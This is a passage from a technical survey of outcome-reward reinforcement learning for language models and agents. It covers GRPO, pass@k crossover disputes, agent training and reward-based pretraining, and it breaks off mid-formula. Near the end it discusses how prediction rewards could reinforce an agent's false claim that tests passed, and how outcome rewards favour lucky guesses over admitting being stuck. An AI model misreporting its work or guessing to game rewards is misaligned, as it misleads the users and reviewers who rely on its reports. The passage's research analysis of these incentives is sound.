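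If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that GRPO makes progress only when at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, that probability is only 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%, 15% at 1% and 81% at 10%. At the 0.1% rate, a group would need nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of containing a success.

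There is also nothing to compare when all 16 attempts succeed, which happens in 85% of groups if the model succeeds on 99% of attempts. A model therefore learns fastest from outcome rewards when it succeeds about half the time, and it gains the last few points of reliability slowly, much as it does in the repeated retraining that Douglas and colleagues analysed.

### Could the model already do it?

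Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. One test is to give the model from before reinforcement learning many more attempts. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 99.4%. Training that raised the success rate to 80% would therefore increase pass@1 by 78 percentage points but pass@256 by less than one. If training had instead taught the model to solve a problem it could never solve before, the gap between the two models would remain at any k. Papers in this dispute often call the earlier model the "base" even when it has had instruction tuning, so "starting model" is a safer term.

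Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, the starting models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all base models that had not been fine-tuned. Another group had already trained them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The trained models did much better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although those starting models had already been fine-tuned.

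With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess a right answer without being able to solve the problem. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models ever got right. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

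In one training run, rewarding successes raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. The model did better on average but no longer solved some problems even in 256 attempts. After training with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Rewarding successes apparently hadn't added ability. By contrast, learning from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did add ability, and the resulting model beat its starting model at every k.

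Even if outcome rewards only make a model succeed more often at tasks it can already do, that is much of what reliability means. A high pass@256 helps only if something can pick out a successful attempt, and an agent that sends emails or issues refunds often gets a single try. Raising the success rate on a task from 2% to 80% raises the chance of three successes in a row from 0.0008% to 51%. The drawback is that the model stops solving some problems it could solve before, and an average score hides this.

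### Crossovers and token limits

The claim that starting models overtake trained ones depends on their pass@k curves crossing, but chance errors can easily make the curves appear to cross when they don't. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so if one is too high by chance, the next probably is too. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) introduces a test that compares both models on the same problems and considers all values of k together. A crossover counts as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

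Yang applied the test to nine public models at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after correcting for the number of tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

The token limit also affects the result. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and starting models usually write longer attempts. The table shows how DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained on mathematics, performed on the same 1,000 problems when Yang changed only the limit.

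| Token limit | Starting model's attempts cut off | Trained model's attempts cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) |

There was no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, more than half of the trained model's lead came from the starting model running out of tokens. In programming, the lower limit favored the starting model instead. Two trained models beat it on single attempts at 8,000 tokens but trailed it at every k at 2,000.

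Crossovers can still occur. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell about 2 points behind their starting model at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. The tests that found no crossover are weak evidence against one, because many had little chance of detecting it. Yang estimated that chance at about 21% in one case.

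Chen Yang also compared results on individual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved each of two olympiad-qualifying problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, the success rate on hard problems rose. The losses at large k, where k is the number of attempts allowed per problem, came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer. It still failed most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of the starting model's correct reasoning.

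The trained model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it scores perfectly for consistency. A user who ran it again to check whether the answers agreed would be falsely reassured.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) divides the gain on single attempts into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the tokens run out. Reliability, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one. To allow for luck, Yang subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

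For the problems outside reach, let f be the share of attempts that finish and c the share of finished attempts that are correct. Then

finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × c₁
reliability = f₀ × (c₁ − c₀)

where 0 marks the starting model and 1 the trained one. Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and is right in half of those, so it scores 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and is right in 60% of those, so it scores 54%. Finishing accounts for 18 points of the gain and reliability for 6. A benchmark would report only the 24.

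Shan Yang applied this to 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on physics and mathematics. All had started as "thinking" models. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models mostly had the knowledge they needed. On problems where the trained models had the advantage at 4,000 tokens, they averaged 68% and the starting models averaged 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

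The results differ when each model has the token limit it trained with. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at that limit. Reliability rose in all 16, adding 3.2 points on average, while finishing added 0.2. Across all 20 models, reach averaged 0.3 points on physics and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved most of them when given more attempts, and on others the two models' answers differed only in form. That left five real gains in physics. In a separate check, a language model identified the step that made the difference on problems the trained model solved more often than the starting model. All 26 steps it identified also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts. On 17 of the 26 problems,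 the starting model had written the step even in failed attempts but hadn't carried it through.

In that last result, the model had the necessary ability but didn't fully use it, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by a lack of goal-directedness. If the finding holds more widely, outcome rewards add goal-directedness as well as consistency, because they penalise attempts in which the model has the right idea and then drops it.

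However, the definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never solved a problem but left one of its eight attempts unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems supplied between a tenth and a third of the total gain. The main physics set also excluded problems that one 8-billion-parameter model never solved, which limits how much reach it can show, though reach was also small on a harder, unfiltered set. Most of the training runs were small by the standards of the largest labs. ProRL v2, which had 3,000 training steps, accounted for two of the five real gains. These results are weak grounds for concluding that the OpenAI model that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem was only repeating what its base model could have written in a few hundred tries.

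### Tasks with many steps

An agent's task may take many turns, whereas a maths problem can be solved in one long answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the environment at most T times. Extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film before it knows whose nationality to search for.

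Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, were trained further, one with SFT on 200 expert search trajectories and the other with GRPO on the same 200 problems. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
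| Mathematics, without a search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions with two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the GRPO model scored slightly lower on single attempts (33.5% against 36.3%), caught up at about k = 4 attempts, and scored 4 points higher at k = 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent something new.

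Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The 4-point gap comes from five problems that only the GRPO model solved and one that only the starting model solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. GRPO is supposed to raise success on single attempts, but this run lowered it on these questions, so it isn't a very good test of what successful training adds.

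The contrast with SFT is stronger. Nine of the dependent-search questions were solvable only after GRPO and one only after SFT, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. SFT had made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the GRPO model 46 and the SFT model 15. This is compatible with the benefit that Yue and colleagues found from copying DeepSeek-R1, because the SFT model here copied 200 trajectories built from annotated answers, which are much narrower than a strong model's reasoning.

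In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same measure on four kinds of interactive task: crossing an icy grid, writing programs over several turns, calling functions and querying databases. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but only if they had enough turns. The table shows how often the smaller model solved a task at least once in eight attempts. "Varied limits" is a version of GRPO in which the number of turns changed from task to task during training.

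| Task | Quarter of the turns: start | GRPO | Varied limits | All turns: start | GRPO | Varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy grid | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Function calls | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Databases | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With few turns, ordinary GRPO gave no advantage. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained model and the starting model in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained model chose better in 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the grid situations. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. After the inserted error, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

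This is probably the clearest evidence of what outcome rewards add for agents. The trained model's individual steps were no better overall, and during the programming run their average quality fell while success on whole tasks rose. The model had become better at recovering from its mistakes. Expert demonstrations seldom teach this skill, and DAgger needs an expert to supply examples of it. With an outcome reward, the model practices recovering from the mistakes it makes during training.

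But an agent can recover from a mistake only if it has time and the mistake can be undone. Ordinary GRPO, with its fixed turn limit, doesn't reward a careful first move more than a careless one followed by a repair. When the limit varies, carelessness can make the agent fail some tasks. Varying the limit raised scores by about 7.5 points on average across both model sizes and three algorithms when agents had a quarter of the turns, and it didn't lower scores overall when they had all of them. That should encourage developers who train agents for work with irreversible steps, though the experiment limited turns and didn't test irreversible actions.

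Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest why long tasks may differ from maths problems. In command-line work, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. These differences accumulated over many steps, so the two models assigned very different probabilities to whole runs. Suppose the starting model is half as likely as the trained model to make the right move at each of 20 steps. It could still make any one of those moves, but it would complete the whole sequence about a million times less often, which is too rare to find by sampling in practice. If training makes such a run routine, whether it has created an ability or only made an existing one reliable is mostly a matter of definition.

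It is unclear from these measurements whether the starting models would catch up on these tasks with more attempts. Zhu and colleagues' detailed results are for eight attempts, and the crossovers in mathematics mostly occurred at more than eight.

### What earlier training has to supply

An outcome reward can only act on successes, so its value depends on what the model can do when reinforcement learning begins. This is hard to know for real models because nobody can say exactly what their pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem by training models of 100 million parameters entirely on computer-generated arithmetic puzzles, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The pretraining puzzles needed between 2 and 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used puzzles from one of four ranges of difficulty, and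 an answer counted only if every step was right.

On puzzles within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder puzzles by up to 42 points. Training on puzzles with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, gave no such gain. The two sides of the dispute may both be right about the tasks they studied. Standard maths benchmarks resemble material that models have already seen often, which leaves reinforcement learning little room to add new ability.

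The researchers also tested whether skill would carry over to puzzles with a different story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo. If the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't transfer the skill to it. At 1%, it could, even for puzzles that took 20 operations, when the pretraining examples in that setting took only two, so pretraining only had to make the model familiar with the basic pieces of the task.

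In another comparison, Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. For puzzles just beyond the pretraining range, using most of it for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt results. For the hardest puzzles, it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning, after a modest amount of mid-training. They therefore recommend the first mixture to developers who want reliability on familiar kinds of task and the second to those who want a model to explore. The experiments used tiny models and artificial puzzles, so developers can't use them to set exact proportions for a coding agent, but it seems plausible that the same general pattern would hold.

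Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns the question into a diagnosis. The first thing to measure is whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each step when somebody sets the step up for it. Three regimes follow:

- **Amplification.** The model can do the steps and sometimes solves the whole task. Outcome rewards should work.
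- **Composition-limited.** It can do the steps but hardly ever puts them together. It may need examples of complete solutions, easier versions of the task or rewards along the way.
- **Acquisition-limited.** It can't do some of the steps. Mid-training, SFT or learning from a stronger model has to come first.

Many of the base models that Yu and colleagues tested on software tasks seem composition-limited. They solved no tasks on their own, but often wrote a working fix when they took over at the decisive step.

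Qu tested the scheme on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The test problems combine two to four operations and include both kinds. Three small models received different supervised training and then identical GRPO. The table shows how often each model succeeded on a single attempt before and after GRPO.

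| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

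After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from GRPO. Knowing every step isn't enough for a model to learn this way if it never samples a complete solution. A hundred examples of complete solutions were enough to get learning started.

Gemma supports the same point, although it seems to be an exception. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO began. A few successes can be enough because each one makes the next more likely. A developer should measure success on the tasks the model will train on, since a zero on a separate test may be misleading.

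The second measurement, testing each step on its own, was less useful. The models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 combined problems still failed at G when tested on it separately, though they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Success rates predicted which models would learn, and Qu acknowledges that testing the steps has not yet improved on checking whether the model ever succeeds. Testing the steps mainly helps to explain why a model is stuck.

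Models need certain habits as well as skills. Qu describes work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who identified four habits associated with improvement under reinforcement learning: checking one's work, backtracking from a dead end, setting intermediate goals and reasoning backwards from the desired result. Models that lacked these habits gained less from the same training, and further pretraining on text rich in them made later gains much larger. Agents need the same habits when they rerun a test or revert an edit. If ordinary text rarely shows people doing these things, a base model will rarely try them, and an outcome reward will have few examples to reinforce. Mid-training data can therefore make later reinforcement learning more effective, in addition to raising the model's score at the time.

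These results suggest how a capable agent could arise without a better agent to copy. Zhang, Neubig and Yue advise developers to choose tasks that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and to repeat the selection as it improves. The model then starts to occasionally solve tasks that it always failed before. Training on ordinary text would only have to make a model able to solve some short, easy tasks. Nobody has yet shown that this process can turn a model trained only on ordinary text into a full software agent, and a gap anywhere in the range of task difficulty could stop it.

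### When fine-tuning gets in the way

Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model until it scores as high as possible can leave it worse off after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. Models that went over the same examples eight times during SFT scored higher at the end of that stage than models that went over them twice, but clearly lower after GRPO.

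The effect varied between models. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving through four passes of SFT, but more than two passes did not improve its score after GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, SFT substantially raised the score before GRPO but lowered the score after it. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick early gains but a worse final result. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

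A likely reason is that repeated fine-tuning makes a model's attempts too similar. GRPO learns from differences between attempts in a group, and 16 attempts that follow the same plan will tend to succeed or fail together. Fine-tuning can reduce variety sharply. Zhai and colleagues' SFT model used 15 different sequences of searches instead of 40, although they didn't then train it with GRPO.

Less fine-tuning isn't always better. For the same amount of computing, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO. Kang and colleagues recommend watching the loss on unseen examples and pass@k at large k instead of the immediate score. If the loss climbs while the score is still improving, the model is overfitting and will probably gain less later. A high pass@k at large k is a good sign because it shows that there are successes to reinforce.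 Using these measures raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the final results by as much as 0.5.

Their evidence comes from mathematics, and agent training may behave differently. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the very large SFT stages in some agent pipelines, and to ask whether training on rewards could start earlier, before imitation has narrowed what the model will try.

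## Can reward be used during pretraining itself?

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, but that feedback doesn't measure success at a task. An outcome reward does, but only once per attempt, and attempts get longer as tasks get harder. Several groups have therefore tried using rewards during pretraining, mostly by rewarding a model for predicting text well.

### How much an outcome reward can teach

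In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates the most a model could learn from each kind of training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A model well into pretraining can also use the preceding text, which leaves about 3 bits to learn from each token.

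A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote roughly 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per competition maths problem, so it got less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens. If so, pretraining would offer about three million times as much information per token as the reward does.

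Even 1 bit is the best case. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord points out that some bits are more valuable than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth little, while whether a task succeeded nearly always matters to someone who wants it done. Partial credit could also provide more than 1 bit. Still, the gap is so large that it seems worth looking for a reward that arrives more often.

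### Labelling text by quality

An early method used rewards only to label the training text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences or lines and scored each one automatically, for example for how offensive it was. They put a marker meaning "good" before each segment that scored well enough and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model then trained on the ordinary next-token loss, which amounts to maximising

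log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …; θ)

where xᵢ is a segment and cᵢ is its marker. To get good text, the user starts the output with the "good" marker.

The models had 124 million parameters, and each trained on 3.3 billion tokens, with or without the markers. The comparison therefore matched the amount of text but not the small amount of extra computation needed to score it. The markers cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and left performance on standard language tests about the same. Adding the markers only after ordinary pretraining, for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, was much less effective. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' stories about aligned AI were nearly as effective when added late.

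These markers avoid predictor-policy incoherence, unlike success labels on whole trajectories, because a classifier can judge a sentence by itself. Korbak and colleagues' other two rewards were for leaving out personal information and for following a Python style guide, and neither depends on whether the code works.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also has the model generate text during training. At each step, a stronger, finished model judges several possible continuations of a document for quality, safety and factual accuracy. These continuations include the original text, the stronger model's rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. Early on, those attempts are poor, so the model learns from the other two, but later its own attempts start to be judged best. This reward doesn't depend on matching the original text, but the method requires an existing good model to act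 as judge.

### Rewarding a correct prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) treats predicting each token as a reinforcement learning problem. The model reads the start of a text, reasons in writing about what comes next and then gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO reinforces the successful ones.

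Any text can therefore supply questions with checkable answers. But the method is still inefficient in the way Ord describes. Ordinary training gets about 3 bits from a token in a single pass, while with this method the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to get at most 1 bit.

The experiment was also very different from pretraining. It started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and it used only 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. Training concentrated on tokens that a smaller model found hard to predict. On the hardest tokens in unseen problems, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% when the starting model predicted directly. When the starting model had to reason first, it was right only 1.4% of the time, so much of the training probably went into learning the unfamiliar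 task of reasoning before predicting a token.

On a separate set of 200 maths questions, the score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. After both models had trained on outcome rewards, the new model still led, 58.3% to 52.7%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered the score to 10.7%, but this control may exaggerate the new method's advantage over continued pretraining. Finished solutions leave out most of the reasoning, so training on them may have taught a reasoning model to stop reasoning. Dong and colleagues don't report matching the compute, and they acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a standard base model and on general text.

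### Rewarding a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, start from base models and replace the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. The model writes a thought c before the next token xₜ, and the reward is

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c; θ) − log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; φ)

Here θ is the current weights and φ is a slowly updated average of them, used to predict the token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the real token from 20% to 50%, the reward is 0.92, and if it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The model writes 16 thoughts at each chosen position, and training makes the tokens in the higher-reward thoughts more probable.

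This reward needs no checker and can in principle be computed at every position in any text, but the researchers used only one random position per document because each thought can be up to 2,048 tokens long.

The paper's headline result is a 17% relative improvement over continued pretraining for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Both versions read a billion tokens, but RLP used far more compute because it also generated thoughts. RLP led by at most about two points on each of the five maths tests. Most of the difference came from science and general knowledge, partly because continued pretraining lowered the MMLU score from 50.1% to 42.0%.

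A second experiment matched the compute by giving ordinary training 35 times as much text from the same collection of reasoning problems.

| Further training | Text read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction, with RLP's compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

This is the best evidence that such a reward can beat ordinary next-token training, although the table doesn't include the alternative of spending the compute on outcome rewards. A 12-billion-parameter model gained 18.5 points from RLP, but its lead fell to 2.8 points after identical SFT and outcome-reward training. RLP seems to have taught the model early much of what those later stages would have taught it anyway.

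*LoopRPT* (2026) tests a related method on models that run the same layers repeatedly, and includes an outcome-reward control, GRPO. With the same data and number of steps, GRPO lowered the smaller model's score on school maths problems from 78.2% to 4.2%. The drop is so large that the comparison can't show how outcome rewards would have performed if they had been well tuned.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls rewards of this kind pseudo-rewards, because a text can usually continue in many valid ways but only one counts as right. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) reduces the problem by asking for the next phrase, sentence or reasoning step instead of the next token. Requiring an exact match with the next segment proved too strict, since a reasonable answer might continue into later segments. The target is still the text that somebody happened to write, as *Matching Features,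 Not Tokens* (2026) points out about all three methods. RLP's mathematics supports this point, since its expected reward is exactly the amount by which the thought lowers the next-token loss.

### Starting outcome rewards early

Another approach keeps the outcome reward but applies it earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO on maths problems, rewarding correct answers.

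Applying GRPO after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised success on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. The initial 2% gave GRPO some successes to reinforce. The 18% comes from runs that worked, though, and with some random seeds the earliest checkpoints didn't improve at all. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone did as well as SFT followed by GRPO, when SFT had one worked solution per problem.

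On harder competition problems, outcome rewards did worse than SFT. The benefit of early rewards also depended on having relevant text in pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from GRPO much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that SFT before GRPO causes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts fell slightly when GRPO followed SFT, but rose when they applied GRPO directly. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the narrowing in maths models that had started as base models. Some of those losses also appeared only after more than 32 attempts.

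Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, so they didn't test whether early rewards are a good use of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by fitting a formula that predicts results from model size, amount of pretraining text and reinforcement learning compute. It predicts that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, while the best amount of text for a given pretraining budget stays close to the usual rule. The extrapolation stops at 10²¹ operations, far below the budgets of the largest labs.

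### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the stages don't need different algorithms at all. Let p(x) be a model's chance of success on task x, and let π(y | x) be the probability it gives to attempt y. Then

∇ log p(x) = E[∇ log π(y | x)], averaged over successful attempts

The left side is the direction that raises the log of the success rate. The right side is ordinary next-token training on the model's own successes, as in Douglas and colleagues' repeated retraining. One weighted loss can therefore cover both pretraining text and the model's attempts. Pretraining text gets a weight of 1, prompts and failed attempts get 0, and each success gets 1 divided by the observed success rate. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 4.

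If all training stages use the same loss, developers can mix their data in any proportion. Song and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles with a model of 124 million parameters. Their staged runs used general text, then worked puzzle solutions, then rewards. Their unified runs mixed the solutions into the last part of pretraining and again into reinforcement learning. The best unified runs ended with higher accuracy than the staged runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training.

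The comparison counted the compute used in all stages. On puzzles of the sizes used in training, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was more accurate at budgets in between. The researchers also tried more unified mixtures than staged ones, which gives the best unified result an advantage.

Even in the unified runs, the rewards began after the main pretraining phase, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping some text in the mixture during reinforcement learning than for rewarding a model early. A test with a 0.76-billion-parameter model also supports keeping some text. Adding up to 5% of mid-training text during reinforcement learning on maths left maths accuracy about the same. When the models later trained on coding rewards, all those that had kept some text finished with higher coding accuracy than the staged model.

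### What this shows about agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and exam questions, where the model answers once without interacting with an environment. For agents, rewards based on prediction could also reinforce false claims about what the model has done. Suppose RLP trains on a pull request that says "this fixes the rounding error". A thought claiming that the tests had passed would make this sentence easier to predict, so it could earn a reward even though the model had run no tests.

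Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that reasoning text alone did not make a strong agent, and that adding tool use to pretraining improved later SFT and reinforcement learning. But the model learned from the added records by imitating them, without a reward.

The closest agent equivalent of these methods rewards a model for predicting what its environment will do. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters acted in ALFWorld's simulated household, then learned to predict the next observation after each action, earning a reward when its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real observation. Its success rate on household tasks rose from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing them. Rewarding only completed tasks raised it to 81.0%, and rewarding prediction first and then completed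 tasks raised it to 87.9%.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the benefit came from the accuracy of the predictions. They repeated the training with predictions scored against observations from other moments, and again with rewards decided by a coin flip. The table shows the results on ALFWorld when the prompt listed the allowed actions.

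| Reward | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the real observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training towards wrong observations kept 89% of the gain on single attempts, even though it made the model much worse at predicting. All three kinds of training cut the share of steps on which the model failed to carry out an action from 63% to under 20%, and the model got stuck in loops far less often. These improvements evidently didn't require an accurate picture of the household. RPT and RLP could be tested the same way, since comparing them with next-token training can't separate the effect of the reward's content from the effect of practising written reasoning.

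When Che and colleagues removed the list of allowed actions, the model had to compose its own, as most agents do. Rewarding accurate prediction then gave the worst result of the three, with 9.0% success on single attempts, compared with 14.5% for wrong observations and 14.3% for coin flips.

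## Can reliability itself be rewarded?

Suppose an agent can't find the discount bug. It could tell the user it is stuck or submit a guess that has a 5% chance of passing the test. Most users would rather hear that the agent is stuck, because somebody has to review a wrong patch and may miss the error. But an outcome reward gives the honest message 0 and the guess 0.05 on average.

### Why guessing pays

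In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a chance p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, use this kind of scoring.

GRPO turns the same scoring into a training signal. If one of 16 attempts is a lucky guess, 14 are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is 0.06. The lucky guess gets a weight of 0.94, while "I don't know" and the wrong answers each get −0.06. Training then makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to admit that it doesn't know.

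The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model with confidence p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

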